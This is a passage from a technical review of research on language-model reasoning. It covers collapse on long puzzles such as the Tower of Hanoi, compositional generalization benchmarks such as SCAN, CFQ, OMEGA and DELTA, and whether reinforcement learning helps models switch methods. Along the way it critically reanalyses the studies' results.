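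They also examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix-rank problems, using o4-mini to label each step. Calculation took up about 65% of the text at level 1 but less than 40% at level 7, while guesses about the answer took up a larger share. The model's calculations were more accurate at higher levels, so arithmetic slips do not fully explain the decline. As in Pang and Wang's experiment, the model seems to have replaced a long but workable method with guessing.

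*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar collapse on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, among others, with 25 attempts per puzzle size, and required the models to list every move.

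Shojaee and colleagues found that accuracy fell to almost zero once puzzles exceeded a certain size, which depended on the puzzle and the model. As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer reasoning traces, then shorter ones as they approached that size, although most had plenty of their token budget left. Giving the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise, and suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers.

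### Which objections hold up?

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments measured the models' ability to produce long outputs more than their ability to reason. At about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution would not fit in the 64,000 tokens that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. But most of the models collapsed with fewer than nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges, and a nine-disk solution uses less than a tenth of the limit.

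A small chance of error on each move can also add up over many moves. The last column shows how often a model would solve each puzzle if it solved 95% of five-disk puzzles and made errors independently, at the same rate per move, on larger ones.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them | Expected accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 95% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 66% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 43% |
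| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 18% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so accuracy would fall sharply even if the error rate per move stayed constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell even more sharply than that. It was almost perfect with five disks, but with eight or more, almost none of the solutions in its reasoning traces were correct. Either its error rate rose with the size of the puzzle or it stopped trying to write complete solutions.

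Lawsen favours the second explanation and cites a replication in which a model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This would also explain why the reasoning traces became shorter. One example does not show how many of the failures came from stopping early, however. A model that stops early has still failed to follow the prompt, but it may have learned the method.

To test this, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could therefore produce a method that works for any number of disks. This is weak evidence that they had generalised from smaller puzzles, because the program is a standard textbook example that probably appeared many times in their training data. It does show that a model can fail to list the moves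 and still be able to produce a method for finding them. The models also did no better when given the algorithm, which supports this.

Lawsen's objection to the river-crossing puzzle is decisive for the larger versions. The puzzle asks for a way to get pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving any actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for puzzles with four or more pairs. With that boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so those results should not count as failures.

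But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 moves. The token limit and the unsolvable puzzles can't explain this failure. The number of moves can't either, since the same model could make more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen points out that each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to choose, so the length of a solution is a poor guide to difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that river-crossing puzzles of this size are rare on the web and that the model had seen few examples. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't tell them apart from this experiment without knowing what was in the training data.

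The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Shojaee and colleagues made. Leading models of early 2025 often failed to carry out long procedures in text, even when they had the algorithm, and they could fail on short puzzles too, but these failures do not establish a fundamental barrier. Sun, Hu and colleagues, Shojaee and colleagues, and Lawsen all tested models from the first half of 2025, so their results do not show where a leading model of late 2026 would fail, with or without the ability to run code.

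## Can models combine skills they learned separately?

Models can often combine two skills when the result of one feeds into the other, especially if their training included some combined problems. Training on each skill only separately works less reliably, and there is little evidence that it helps when a problem requires merging two skills into a new method. Researchers first studied such combinations with small networks and artificial commands.

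### SCAN: familiar words in new commands

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a set of about 21,000 commands that a network has to translate into actions. "Walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "jump around left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump, four times in a row. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the usual design for language at the time, only on commands from this set, so they knew exactly which combinations the networks had seen.

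With a random split between training and test commands, the networks translated over 99% of the test commands into the correct actions. Two other splits were much harder. In one, the length split, the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48. The best network translated 21% of these test commands correctly. This split mostly tests whether a network can apply the same rules to commands that need more actions.

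In the "jump" split, the training set contained "jump" only as a one-word command, alongside longer commands with other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run around left". The test set consisted of longer commands with "jump", and the best network got 1.2% of them right.

A person would guess that "jump" behaves like "walk", but the training data contained no evidence that it does. When Lake and Baroni withheld "turn left" from longer commands instead, accuracy was about 90%, probably because left turns also occur in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left". After they added a few dozen longer "jump" commands to the training set, the network could solve most of the other "jump" commands. The networks could therefore use a word in new combinations only after seeing it in some others.

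### CFQ: measuring how new the combinations are

The "jump" split also changes how common a word is, since "jump" appears in every test command but in only a small part of the training set. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2020) wanted to keep each part equally common in training and test, and change only how the parts are combined. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, they introduced CFQ, which has about 240,000 questions, mostly about films, that a model has to translate into database queries.

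*Measuring Compositional Generalization* calls the parts of a question atoms and their combinations compounds. Suppose the training questions ask who directed *Alien* and who produced *Jaws*, while the test questions ask who produced *Alien* and who directed *Jaws*. The verbs and film titles are equally common in both sets, but no pairing of verb and title appears in both.

To measure such differences, let pₖ be the share of item k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. The divergence is

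D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α),

which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

For example, let one compound make up 90% of the training set and 10% of the test set, and let a second compound make up the rest of each. The compound divergence is

1 − (0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9) ≈ 0.15.

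If the second compound never appears in training, the divergence rises to 1 − 0.1^0.9, or about 0.87. Because α is low, the measure depends mainly on whether a compound appears in training, and much less on how often.

Keysers and colleagues then searched for splits with almost no atom divergence (at most 0.02) and a compound divergence of about 0.7. Three network designs, including the transformer, scored over 97% on a random split but averaged 15% to 19% on these splits. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose, which suggests that the new combinations caused the failures.

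### How later methods did on both tests

Researchers have since come close to solving both tests, mostly with methods that split a problem into parts. In *Compositional Generalization by Learning Analytical Expressions* (2020), Liu, An and colleagues reached 100% on SCAN's splits with a network that substitutes variables for phrases it has already translated. Large-scale pretraining alone helped less. In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020), Furrer, van Zee and colleagues reported that a pretrained transformer with 11 billion parameters averaged about 40% on CFQ's hard splits.

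Prompts that show the model how to break up a problem worked much better. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) used 14 examples to show a version of GPT-3 how to break a command into shorter ones and translate them in order. The model scored at least 99% on every SCAN split, compared with 16% on the length split with ordinary step-by-step prompts. It may have seen SCAN during pretraining, but that can't explain the difference because it would apply equally to both kinds of prompt. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to CFQ and averaged 95% on the hard splits.

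In these prompting studies, people decided how to divide the problem. The high scores show that a model can handle new combinations when it is given a way to divide them, but not that it can work out the division itself.

### OMEGA and DELTA disagree

More recent tests measure whether language models can combine skills instead of words. For OMEGA's compositional tests, Sun, Hu and colleagues trained a model on two types of maths problem, then tested it on problems that need both skills. The model often scored above 69% on the types it had practised, but in most settings its accuracy on the combined problems rose by only a few points, if at all. For example, practice with the greatest common divisor (GCD) of integers and the roots of polynomials did not help it find the GCD of two polynomials.

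Sun, Hu and colleagues conclude that models that master two skills separately still fail to combine them. In one of their settings, however, the model had mastered only one of the two. It practised rotating polygons and counting patterns in random words, and was then tested on a combined task, counting rectangles in a dodecagon. Training raised its accuracy on rotations from 13% to about 80%, but on patterns only from 6% to 22%. Its accuracy on the combined task still rose from 5% to 20%, the largest such gain in any setting.

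To find out why some settings improved, Sun, Hu and colleagues replaced one or both of the practised skills in the two settings with the best results. The second of these settings combines finding the rank of a matrix with calculating probabilities for shuffled letters.

| Skills practised | Combined problems, polygon setting | Combined problems, matrix setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 5% | 30% |
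| Both original skills | 20% | 38% |
| Rotation or matrix rank, plus a substitute | 10% | 35% |
| Patterns or letter probabilities, plus a substitute | 7% | 29% |
| Two substitutes (linear equations and GCDs) | 2% | 12% |

They infer that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if the skills are conceptually related. But every replacement also removes practice at something the test requires, so a lower score doesn't show that the model had been combining skills, since each skill might help on its own.

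The table allows a rough check of whether the benefits of practising each skill add up. In the polygon setting, rotation practice raises the score 8 points above the bottom row's 2%, and pattern practice raises it 5 points. Adding these gives 15%, slightly below the actual 20% for practising both. In the matrix setting, the same sum gives 52%, well above the actual 38%. With at most 50 test problems per setting, either difference could be due to chance.

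Sun, Hu and colleagues also picked these two settings because they had improved the most, which makes it more likely that luck inflated the gains. The largest change in the matrix setting was a drop from 30% to 12%, after the model practised linear equations and GCDs. Narrow training on the wrong skills may therefore be worse than no extra training.

Sun, Cao and colleagues got much better results in DELTA. They trained a model on bouncing-ball scenes with one complication each, and it then solved 60% to 70% of scenes with new combinations, such as a box that both rotates and moves, a moving box with gravity, or several balls in several boxes. Before training, it had solved almost none.

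Combining the complications seems to have added very little difficulty for the model. It solved 70% to 85% of the scenes with one complication, so if the two caused failures independently, it would solve 49% to 72% of the scenes with both. This range is only a rough guide, because both complications depend on the same code for motion and collisions.

Sun, Cao and colleagues attribute the contrast with OMEGA to the difference between merging pieces of code and finding a new line of reasoning. This is plausible, but the training set mixed all six families of scenes, so the model may instead have learned to write one general simulator and fill in the details from the prompt. It would then have nothing to combine at test time. Researchers could test this by checking whether its programs for simple scenes already contain unused code for the other complications.

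### Does training need to include combined problems?

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses made-up string functions with meaningless names, so that pretraining could not have taught them. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the individual functions with the definitions shown. They then hid the definitions, so the model had to remember what each function does.

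Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on problems with two nested functions taught a model to solve compositions it had not seen, including nestings of more than two functions. Neither reinforcement learning on single functions nor fine-tuning on worked solutions to the two-function problems had this effect. The ability carried over to the number puzzle Countdown, provided the model already knew that puzzle's basic skills. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach composition as a new skill.

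Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a case where a model did not combine skills it had learned separately. They used problems in arithmetic modulo 11, some of them chained so that one answer was needed for the next part. In one example, the first part multiplies an unknown number by 5 and gets 5, so the number is 1. The second part adds this 1 to another unknown number and gets 1, so the final answer is 0. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on single problems, and one of them on two-part chains as well. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part chains improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all.

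Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' work, but the two results may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning with two functions, whereas the model that failed to improve had to start with at least three parts. Longer chains provide a weaker learning signal, and Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) explain why mathematically in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*

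They consider a simplified model that already has all the skills it needs and must learn which to use at each step. It only finds out whether its final answer is correct. Whether training reinforces a choice depends on the ratio

P(correct answer | the model makes this choice) / P(correct answer | it makes another choice).

The choice becomes more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. When the right choices have a clear enough advantage, the model learns the correct sequence, and the number of training steps it needs grows with the square of the sequence's length. Without that advantage, training can settle on a wrong sequence. A weak base model can cause this, because a correct early step helps little if the model gets the later steps wrong.

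As a made-up example of how this could affect chains modulo 11, suppose the model gets each part right only 10% of the time. Suppose a chain containing a mistake still ends on the right answer one time in 11, since there are only 11 possible answers. In a two-part chain, getting the first part right doubles the chance of a correct final answer compared with getting it wrong. The increase is only about 10% in a three-part chain and 0.1% in a five-part chain, so in longer chains the model would be rewarded almost as often after a wrong first part as after a correct one.

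Fine-tuning may also have contributed. The version without chains saw only single problems during 20 passes through its fine-tuning data, and may have learned a rigid format with no room for a second part. The models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on two-operation chains had a similar problem on single operations. A direct test would be to start the failed version's reinforcement learning with two-part chains. If it then learned to solve longer chains, the original failure would have come from the starting point and not from a general inability to learn composition through reinforcement learning.

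### Separate and combined practice compared

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared practising skills separately with practising them together. Their tasks involve data structures, which are standard ways for programs to organise information. In a single-operation task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting positions from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined task, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and, after that, insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

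One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on single operations and another on combined tasks, for the same number of steps. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30. Length means the size of the initial data for single operations and the number of operations for combined tasks.

Practice with single operations improved the model on those operations but gave little or no improvement on most combined tasks, while practice with combined tasks improved both. The difference was larger when the tasks mixed insertions with deletions than when they repeated insertions. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same pattern on mixed tasks. He and colleagues also found it in a small experiment with requests that need one or several calls to software tools.

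The comparison favours combined practice because each combined problem contains several operations, so the second copy probably carried out many more operations in the same number of training steps. Giving both copies the same number of operations would show how much of the advantage comes from learning to combine them.

The gap was widest on tasks where the model had to work through separate branches and merge the results. Every copy, including the untrained one, was already nearly perfect at the individual operations. Reinforcement learning teaches a model almost nothing when all its attempts earn the same reward, so it is unsurprising that practising the operations separately changed the model little. But the untrained model's poor results on the combined tasks show that a model can be nearly perfect at individual operations and still fail at tasks that combine them.

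He and colleagues offer two reasons. Errors accumulate over many steps, and combined tasks lead to situations that are rare in separate practice. They express both in one bound:

P(failure on a task of T steps) ≤ C × ε,

where ε is the error rate on single operations and C measures how well separate practice covers the situations in the combined task. At best, C equals T. An error rate of 1% then allows a failure rate of up to 20% on a 20-step task. But if some situation makes up 5% of the steps in the combined task and only 0.5% of the practice problems, C is at least 200 and the bound allows the model to fail every time. The bound doesn't predict that it will. It explains why good scores on the parts are no guarantee of success on the whole.

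Practice with combined tasks brought only modest gains on tasks that needed skills absent from training, such as handling data in several dimensions or turning a story about appointments into a data structure.

### From two maths problems to three

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, tested combined practice on ordinary maths problems. They join two problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. In one example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. These are 5 and 2, so the sum, X, is 7. The second problem asks the model to simplify

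2((5p + Y) − 2p · 4) + (4 − 1 ÷ 3)(6p − 9),

where Y is 6 less than X. Y is therefore 1, and the answer is 16p − 31.

Xu and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models, either on single problems or on joined pairs, and tested them on chains of three.

| Model size | Chains of three, trained on single problems | Chains of three, trained on pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters | 40% | 69% |
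| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

Training on pairs helps with chains of three, but not necessarily because the models became better at combining problems. If a model solves each problem in a chain independently, 40% accuracy on chains of three corresponds to about 74% on each problem, and 69% to about 89%. Better performance on the individual problems could therefore explain much of the gain. The models trained on pairs had also seen the wording that links the problems, which may have helped. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test both models on the individual problems from each chain.

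Some other experiments suggest that using one answer in the next problem does matter. Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of training on the smallest model, using 12,000 problems for each, and averaged its scores on six standard tests of maths and general knowledge. The model scored 30.3% after training on joined pairs and 28.1% after training on single problems. Giving it the answer to the first problem in each pair reduced the score to 28.0%, and placing two problems side by side without a link reduced it to 24.8%. These comparisons used ordinary test questions, so they don't show how much the link contributed to the gains on chains of three.

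Xu and colleagues also report results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developer had already trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary maths problems. It scored 2.3 points higher than its predecessor on single problems and 6.6 points higher on joined pairs. If the two parts of a pair were independent, a gain of 2.3 points on each could add no more than about 4.7 points on pairs. Training on single problems may therefore have improved the model's ability to handle pairs as well, although this is only one comparison.

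### Which explanation fits?

The studies differ both in how the skills fit together and in whether training included combined problems.

| Experiment | How the parts fit together | Combined problems in the extra training | Result on the combined test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OMEGA | Mostly a new, integrated method | None | Little or no gain in most settings |
| DELTA | Merged parts of a program | None | 60–70%, from near zero |
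| Yuan and colleagues | One result feeds into the next | Two functions | Gains on deeper nestings |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | One result feeds into the next | Two parts, then three to five | Large gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | One result feeds into the next | Three to five parts only | No gain |
| He and colleagues | Repeated, mixed or branching operations | None | Little or no gain in most cases |
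| He and colleagues | Repeated, mixed or branching operations | Several operations | Clear gain |
| Xu and colleagues | One result feeds into the next | Pairs | Large gain on chains of three |

The distinction between joining parts and inventing a method explains why OMEGA and DELTA differ, but it doesn't explain the results of He and colleagues. Passing an updated list from one operation to the next requires no new method, yet practising the operations separately barely helped. Length may be part of the reason, since their tasks had up to 30 operations, while DELTA's scenes combined only two complications.

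Practice with combined problems explains most of the other results. It probably teaches the model to notice that a problem has several parts and to decide which skill each part needs. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) identifies these two steps as crucial when a model has to learn a combination from examples in its prompt. Park and colleagues' Countdown results also fit this explanation, because their model solved puzzles with withheld patterns after practising many other combinations of the same operations. DELTA is the main exception, though its training problems were already complete programs with many parts working together.

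The evidence that skills must be related is weaker. It includes OMEGA's replacement experiment and a test by Sun, Cao and colleagues, who used their robot-sorting puzzles to train a model to recognise tapes containing a given sequence of colours. The model reached near-complete success if it had first practised with other colour patterns, but not if it had done about equally difficult practice with tapes that stand for numbers. This shows that related practice can prepare a model for a new task, but the task did not combine two separately learned skills.

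To decide between these explanations, researchers could test the same two skills, such as counting grid paths and finding remainders, in both a chained and an integrated problem. In the chained problem, the model would count the paths and then find the remainder when that total is divided by a given number. In the integrated problem, it would count only the paths whose cell labels add up to a multiple of 3. One copy of the model would practise only the two separate skills. Another would also practise chained and integrated problems made from other skills, so that it learned about combining skills without seeing this pair combined.

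If only the second copy solved the chained problem, the first copy's failure would be due to a lack of practice with combined problems. If both copies solved the chained problem but failed the integrated one, the difficulty would be finding an integrated method. Repeating the experiment with less closely related skills would test whether relatedness matters. For a fair comparison, both copies would need to be equally good at the separate skills. A third copy trained on the integrated problem itself would show whether a model of this size can learn to solve it.

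### Letting a harness divide the task

The prompts that worked on SCAN and CFQ divided each problem into familiar pieces. A harness, the software around a model, can do something similar for much longer tasks. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies several harnesses, including the Recursive Language Model, which stores a long input outside the prompt. The main model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends them to separate calls of a language model and combines the answers. Each call can then be short and familiar even if the whole task is new.

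Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on short versions of six tasks, with and without harnesses, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short training tasks but improved less on the long ones. With a recursive harness, its results on long tasks closely followed its results on short ones. A harness that could run code but not call other models also did well on tasks that a program could solve entirely, such as tracing connections in a graph, but struggled with tasks that required a judgement about each of many pieces of text.

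The recursive harness also helped when the subject changed. After training to classify questions, the model did better on a longer task about identifying spam. The main model could divide the work as before and pass the new judgements to the other calls. These calls were about as accurate in testing as in training on the tasks where Zhang and colleagues could check them.

The main model in these experiments had practised complete tasks, so they don't show that separately learned skills are enough. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues came closer to showing this. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on easier, synthetic tasks that imitate individual calls within the harness, sometimes with fake replies from tools or other models. On eight difficult benchmarks, the trained model scored 26.9% higher on average than the original model in the same harness and used about half as many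 tokens. Separate practice can therefore transfer to complete tasks when the harness keeps each step similar to the practice problems, which corresponds to a small C in He and colleagues' bound.

A harness is less likely to help with OMEGA's harder combinations. For example, to count the arrangements of black and white chips on a grid, a model first has to find a method, which is to give each row and column a colour. The counting is then easy to divide into steps, but a harness has no useful way to divide the problem before the model finds that method.

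## Can models switch to a new method when the learned one fails?

Small models trained on one method solved almost none of the OMEGA and DELTA problems designed to require another. But the old method still works on many of those problems, so failure to switch does not explain all of the low scores. Larger models change approach when they get stuck, but the tests of this mostly involve methods the models already know.

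### An equation with no rational root

OMEGA's polynomial setting shows most clearly what a change of method involves. In training, the model solves equations such as

−36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0.

Dividing by −4 gives 9x³ − 68x² + 103x + 60 = 0. If a fraction p/q in lowest terms solves this equation, p must divide 60 and q must divide 9, which leaves 48 candidates. The candidate 3 is a root. Dividing by x − 3 leaves 9x² − 41x − 20, which factors into (x − 5)(9x + 4), so the other roots are 5 and −4/9.

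The test problem is

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0.

Here all six candidates fail:

| x | −4 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-hand side | −1,748 | −156 | −35 | 27 | 148 | 1,740 |

Factoring fails too, because the polynomial can't be written as a product of lower-degree polynomials with rational coefficients. The equation has one real root, between 0 and 1, but it is irrational.

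To find it exactly, the solver can substitute x = t + a/t and look for a helpful value of a. Expanding the powers gives

x³ = t³ + 3at + 3a²/t + a³/t³

x⁵ = t⁵ + 5at³ + 10a²t + 10a³/t + 5a⁴/t³ + a⁵/t⁵.

In x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x, the coefficient of t³ is therefore 5a + 10, which is zero if a = −2. The same choice removes the terms in t (40 − 60 + 20), 1/t (−80 + 120 − 40) and 1/t³ (80 − 80). What remains is

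t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4.

The result is a quadratic in t⁵, not in t² as Sun, Hu and colleagues describe it. Its solutions, t⁵ = 8 and t⁵ = −4, both give x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), about 0.196.

A model could reach the number without this insight. For small x, the two higher powers hardly matter, so 20x ≈ 4 and x ≈ 0.2. One step of Newton's method, a standard way to improve an approximate root, then gives 0.1962. This is also a change of method, but not the intended one, so a benchmark meant to test for the substitution has to require an exact answer.

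The substitution is also an old technique. Equations of this form are called de Moivre quintics, after a mathematician who died in 1754. A model that solves one may be recalling the technique from its pretraining data, even if it did not practise it in its latest training.

### OMEGA's seven settings

Sun, Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately in seven settings of this kind. Before training, the model usually solved less than 20% of the problems. Training greatly improved its accuracy on familiar problems, by 56 percentage points for matrix rank. On the problems meant to require a new method, its accuracy stayed near zero in most settings and was often exactly 0%.

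The sample problems suggest that these scores do not all measure the same thing:

| Setting | Practised method | Sample test problem | Does the practised method still work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix rank | Elimination | A chequerboard of ones and zeros | Yes |
| Curve crossings | Splitting into cases | Two folded waves that cross 385 times | Only with hundreds of cases |
| Polynomial roots | Searching for rational roots | The quintic above | No |
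| Counting words | Splitting into cases | Words of length n | Not with n left as a variable |
| Integration | Expanding, then integrating each term | A product of two sums | Yes |
| Grid paths | Sorting or listing paths | A wall with one gap | Yes |
| Circles | Coordinates | A chain of five circles | Yes |

The integration problem is to integrate (1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴)(1 − x + x² − x³ + x⁴). The solver is meant to notice that the odd powers cancel, leaving x⁸ + x⁶ + x⁴ + x² + 1. But multiplying out the brackets, the method the model practised, gives the same expression after 25 small products. A model that fails here has probably made an algebra mistake.

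The circle setting produced the only notable improvement, of 10 points. In the sample problem, the first circle has radius 1, and each later circle has its centre at the top of the one before and passes through the ends of that circle's horizontal diameter. The question is how far the top of the fifth circle is from the centre of the first. Each radius is √2 times the previous one, so the distance is

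1 + √2 + 2 + 2√2 + 4 = 7 + 3√2 ≈ 11.24.

A solver can spot the pattern or, with more work, calculate the coordinates circle by circle. When Sun, Hu and colleagues read the model's reasoning traces, they found that it still used its old approach and succeeded only on simple variants. Since each setting has 20 to 50 test problems, the improvement is between two and five problems.

In the matrix setting, training lowered the model's accuracy on the test problems from 70% to 40%. Sun, Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning can entrench brittle habits. The drop is probably real, since the standard error of the difference is about 9 to 15 points, depending on the number of problems. But elimination gives the right answer on the chequerboard matrix, so sticking with elimination can't by itself explain the model's failures. The training matrices were small and written out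 in full, while the test describes an n × n matrix by a rule, so the model may instead have become worse at reading such descriptions. Giving it the same matrices written out in full would check this.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) supports separating these kinds of problem. It reports an audit of 100 of OMEGA's transformative problems, using several versions of a model with about 7 billion parameters. The base model already solved 42 of them. No version solved 34 of the others, most of which were de Moivre quintics or curve-crossing problems, where the practised method helps least. That left only about 24 problems on which one form of training could do better than another, so the average over all 100 is a poor measure of whether training helps a model switch methods.

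Narrow reinforcement learning is not the only obstacle, because the base model also failed on the 34 unsolved problems. Some of this material was even public, since the sample curve-crossing problem comes from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

### Repeating paths in DELTA

DELTA gave a similar result in programming. After training on simple bouncing-ball scenes, Qwen3-4B-Instruct handled new combinations of complications but solved almost none of the scenes where the ball's path repeats exactly. Sun, Cao and colleagues averaged the results over four runs with 100 scenes per setting, so noise is not a concern. They argue that these scenes require discovering new invariants, properties that stay the same as the ball moves.

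A correct general simulator would also solve these scenes, so the model may have failed for a more ordinary reason, such as how fast the box rotates. A square box of the size used in the easiest training scenes is about 318 metres wide. A ball moving at 200 metres per second, the lowest speed in those scenes, crosses it in 1.6 seconds. The box has to turn at least 90 degrees in that time for the path to repeat.

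That is about 57 degrees per second. The box in DELTA's sample prompt has the same radius and a ball of similar speed, but it turns at only 10 degrees per second. Boxes at DELTA's Hard level turn at 57 to 86 degrees per second, and the trained model solved fewer than 10% of Hard scenes. If the repeating scenes kept the easy box size and ball speeds, fast rotation alone could explain much of the failure. A fair comparison would use boxes that rotate equally fast but in which the ball's path doesn't repeat.

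### How reward for one method can crowd out others

Suppose a model uses method A in 90% of its attempts at the training problems and method B in the other 10%. A succeeds 80% of the time and B 60%, so the average reward is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78.

On average, an attempt with A earns 0.02 more than the mean and an attempt with B earns 0.18 less. GRPO reinforces the attempts that do better than the others, so it makes B rarer even though B usually works.

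The drop in B's share of attempts is hard to reverse. When B accounts for 10% of attempts, it almost always appears among OMEGA's 64 attempts at a problem. Once its share has fallen to 0.1%, it appears for only about 6% of problems, so training has few chances to reinforce it. On a test problem that only B can solve, the model is then a hundred times less likely to try the right method on each attempt.

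The training problems give the model no reason to retain method B. In the polynomial setting, every reward came from equations with rational roots, so trying substitutions would only have wasted effort. The test is harsh because the model must keep or find a method that was never rewarded, after about 1,000 problems that all favour another. Developers train large models on far more varied problems, which may preserve more methods. By contrast, rewarding a new method directly can teach a model procedures it could not carry out before.

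In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), Sun, Hu and colleagues suggest that models may need to see diverse strategies before reinforcement learning begins. To test this on OMEGA, they fine-tuned two copies of OLMo3-7B on 50,000 correct solutions each, one set chosen for diverse strategies and the other for similar ones, and then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning. On 500 held-out problems that combine or transform skills, the copy trained on diverse solutions reached a pass@64 of 45.4%, compared with 39.4% for the other.

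In a second comparison, with three Qwen3 models, solutions from several teacher models gave the best pass@64 each time, and the smallest model benefited most. Diversity therefore seems to help. But the reinforcement learning included other problems from the same out-of-distribution pools, so the models could practise the new methods directly. Even after this practice, both copies of OLMo3-7B failed all 64 attempts on more than half of the held-out problems, so many of these problems are evidently hard for a model of this size.

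Another option is to change the reward. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) gives extra credit to correct solutions that use unusual methods, and measures the result with a score called cover@n:

cover@n = (known human methods that appear among n sampled answers) / (all known human methods).

The reference solutions come from textbooks, contest notes and websites, typically three to five per problem. On one competition problem, the original Qwen2.5 model found only one of four known methods in 32 attempts. It did not find more methods than the version trained with the new reward on any problem. Counting methods can reveal when one method has crowded out others, which accuracy can miss because a model can get full marks with a single method. The count is weaker evidence of whether a model can find the one method that works when the usual one fails.

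### Do larger models change approach when they are stuck?

A trained model can fail to switch because it never abandons its first approach or because it has not learned a better one. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) separates these causes with a simple mathematical model. Approach i succeeds with probability θᵢ on each attempt. After a failure, the trained model switches to another approach with probability ρ and otherwise tries the same one again.

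For example, suppose there are only two approaches. The first can't solve the problem, and the second succeeds 30% of the time. A model that starts with the first approach and has room for ten attempts would do as follows:

| Chance of switching after a failure (ρ) | Chance of solving the problem |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 6% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 50% | 77% |

If the second approach never succeeds either, the model has no chance of solving the problem, however often it switches. Encouraging a model to switch can therefore help only when the second approach sometimes works.

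Large models appear to switch methods more often when problems are harder. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts keywords that signal a change of strategy in the reasoning traces of three open-weight models. Switches per 1,000 tokens rose from 1.16 at the lowest of four difficulty levels to 1.81 at the highest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 1.04 to 3.00 for GLM 5.1, and from 1.45 to 3.41 for Kimi K2.6. The models that switched more often also solved more problems.

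This fits the idea that failure triggers switching, but three models are too few to show that switching caused the difference. Keywords are also a crude measure of switching, because a model can mention another approach and then repeat the same calculation, or change method without mentioning it.

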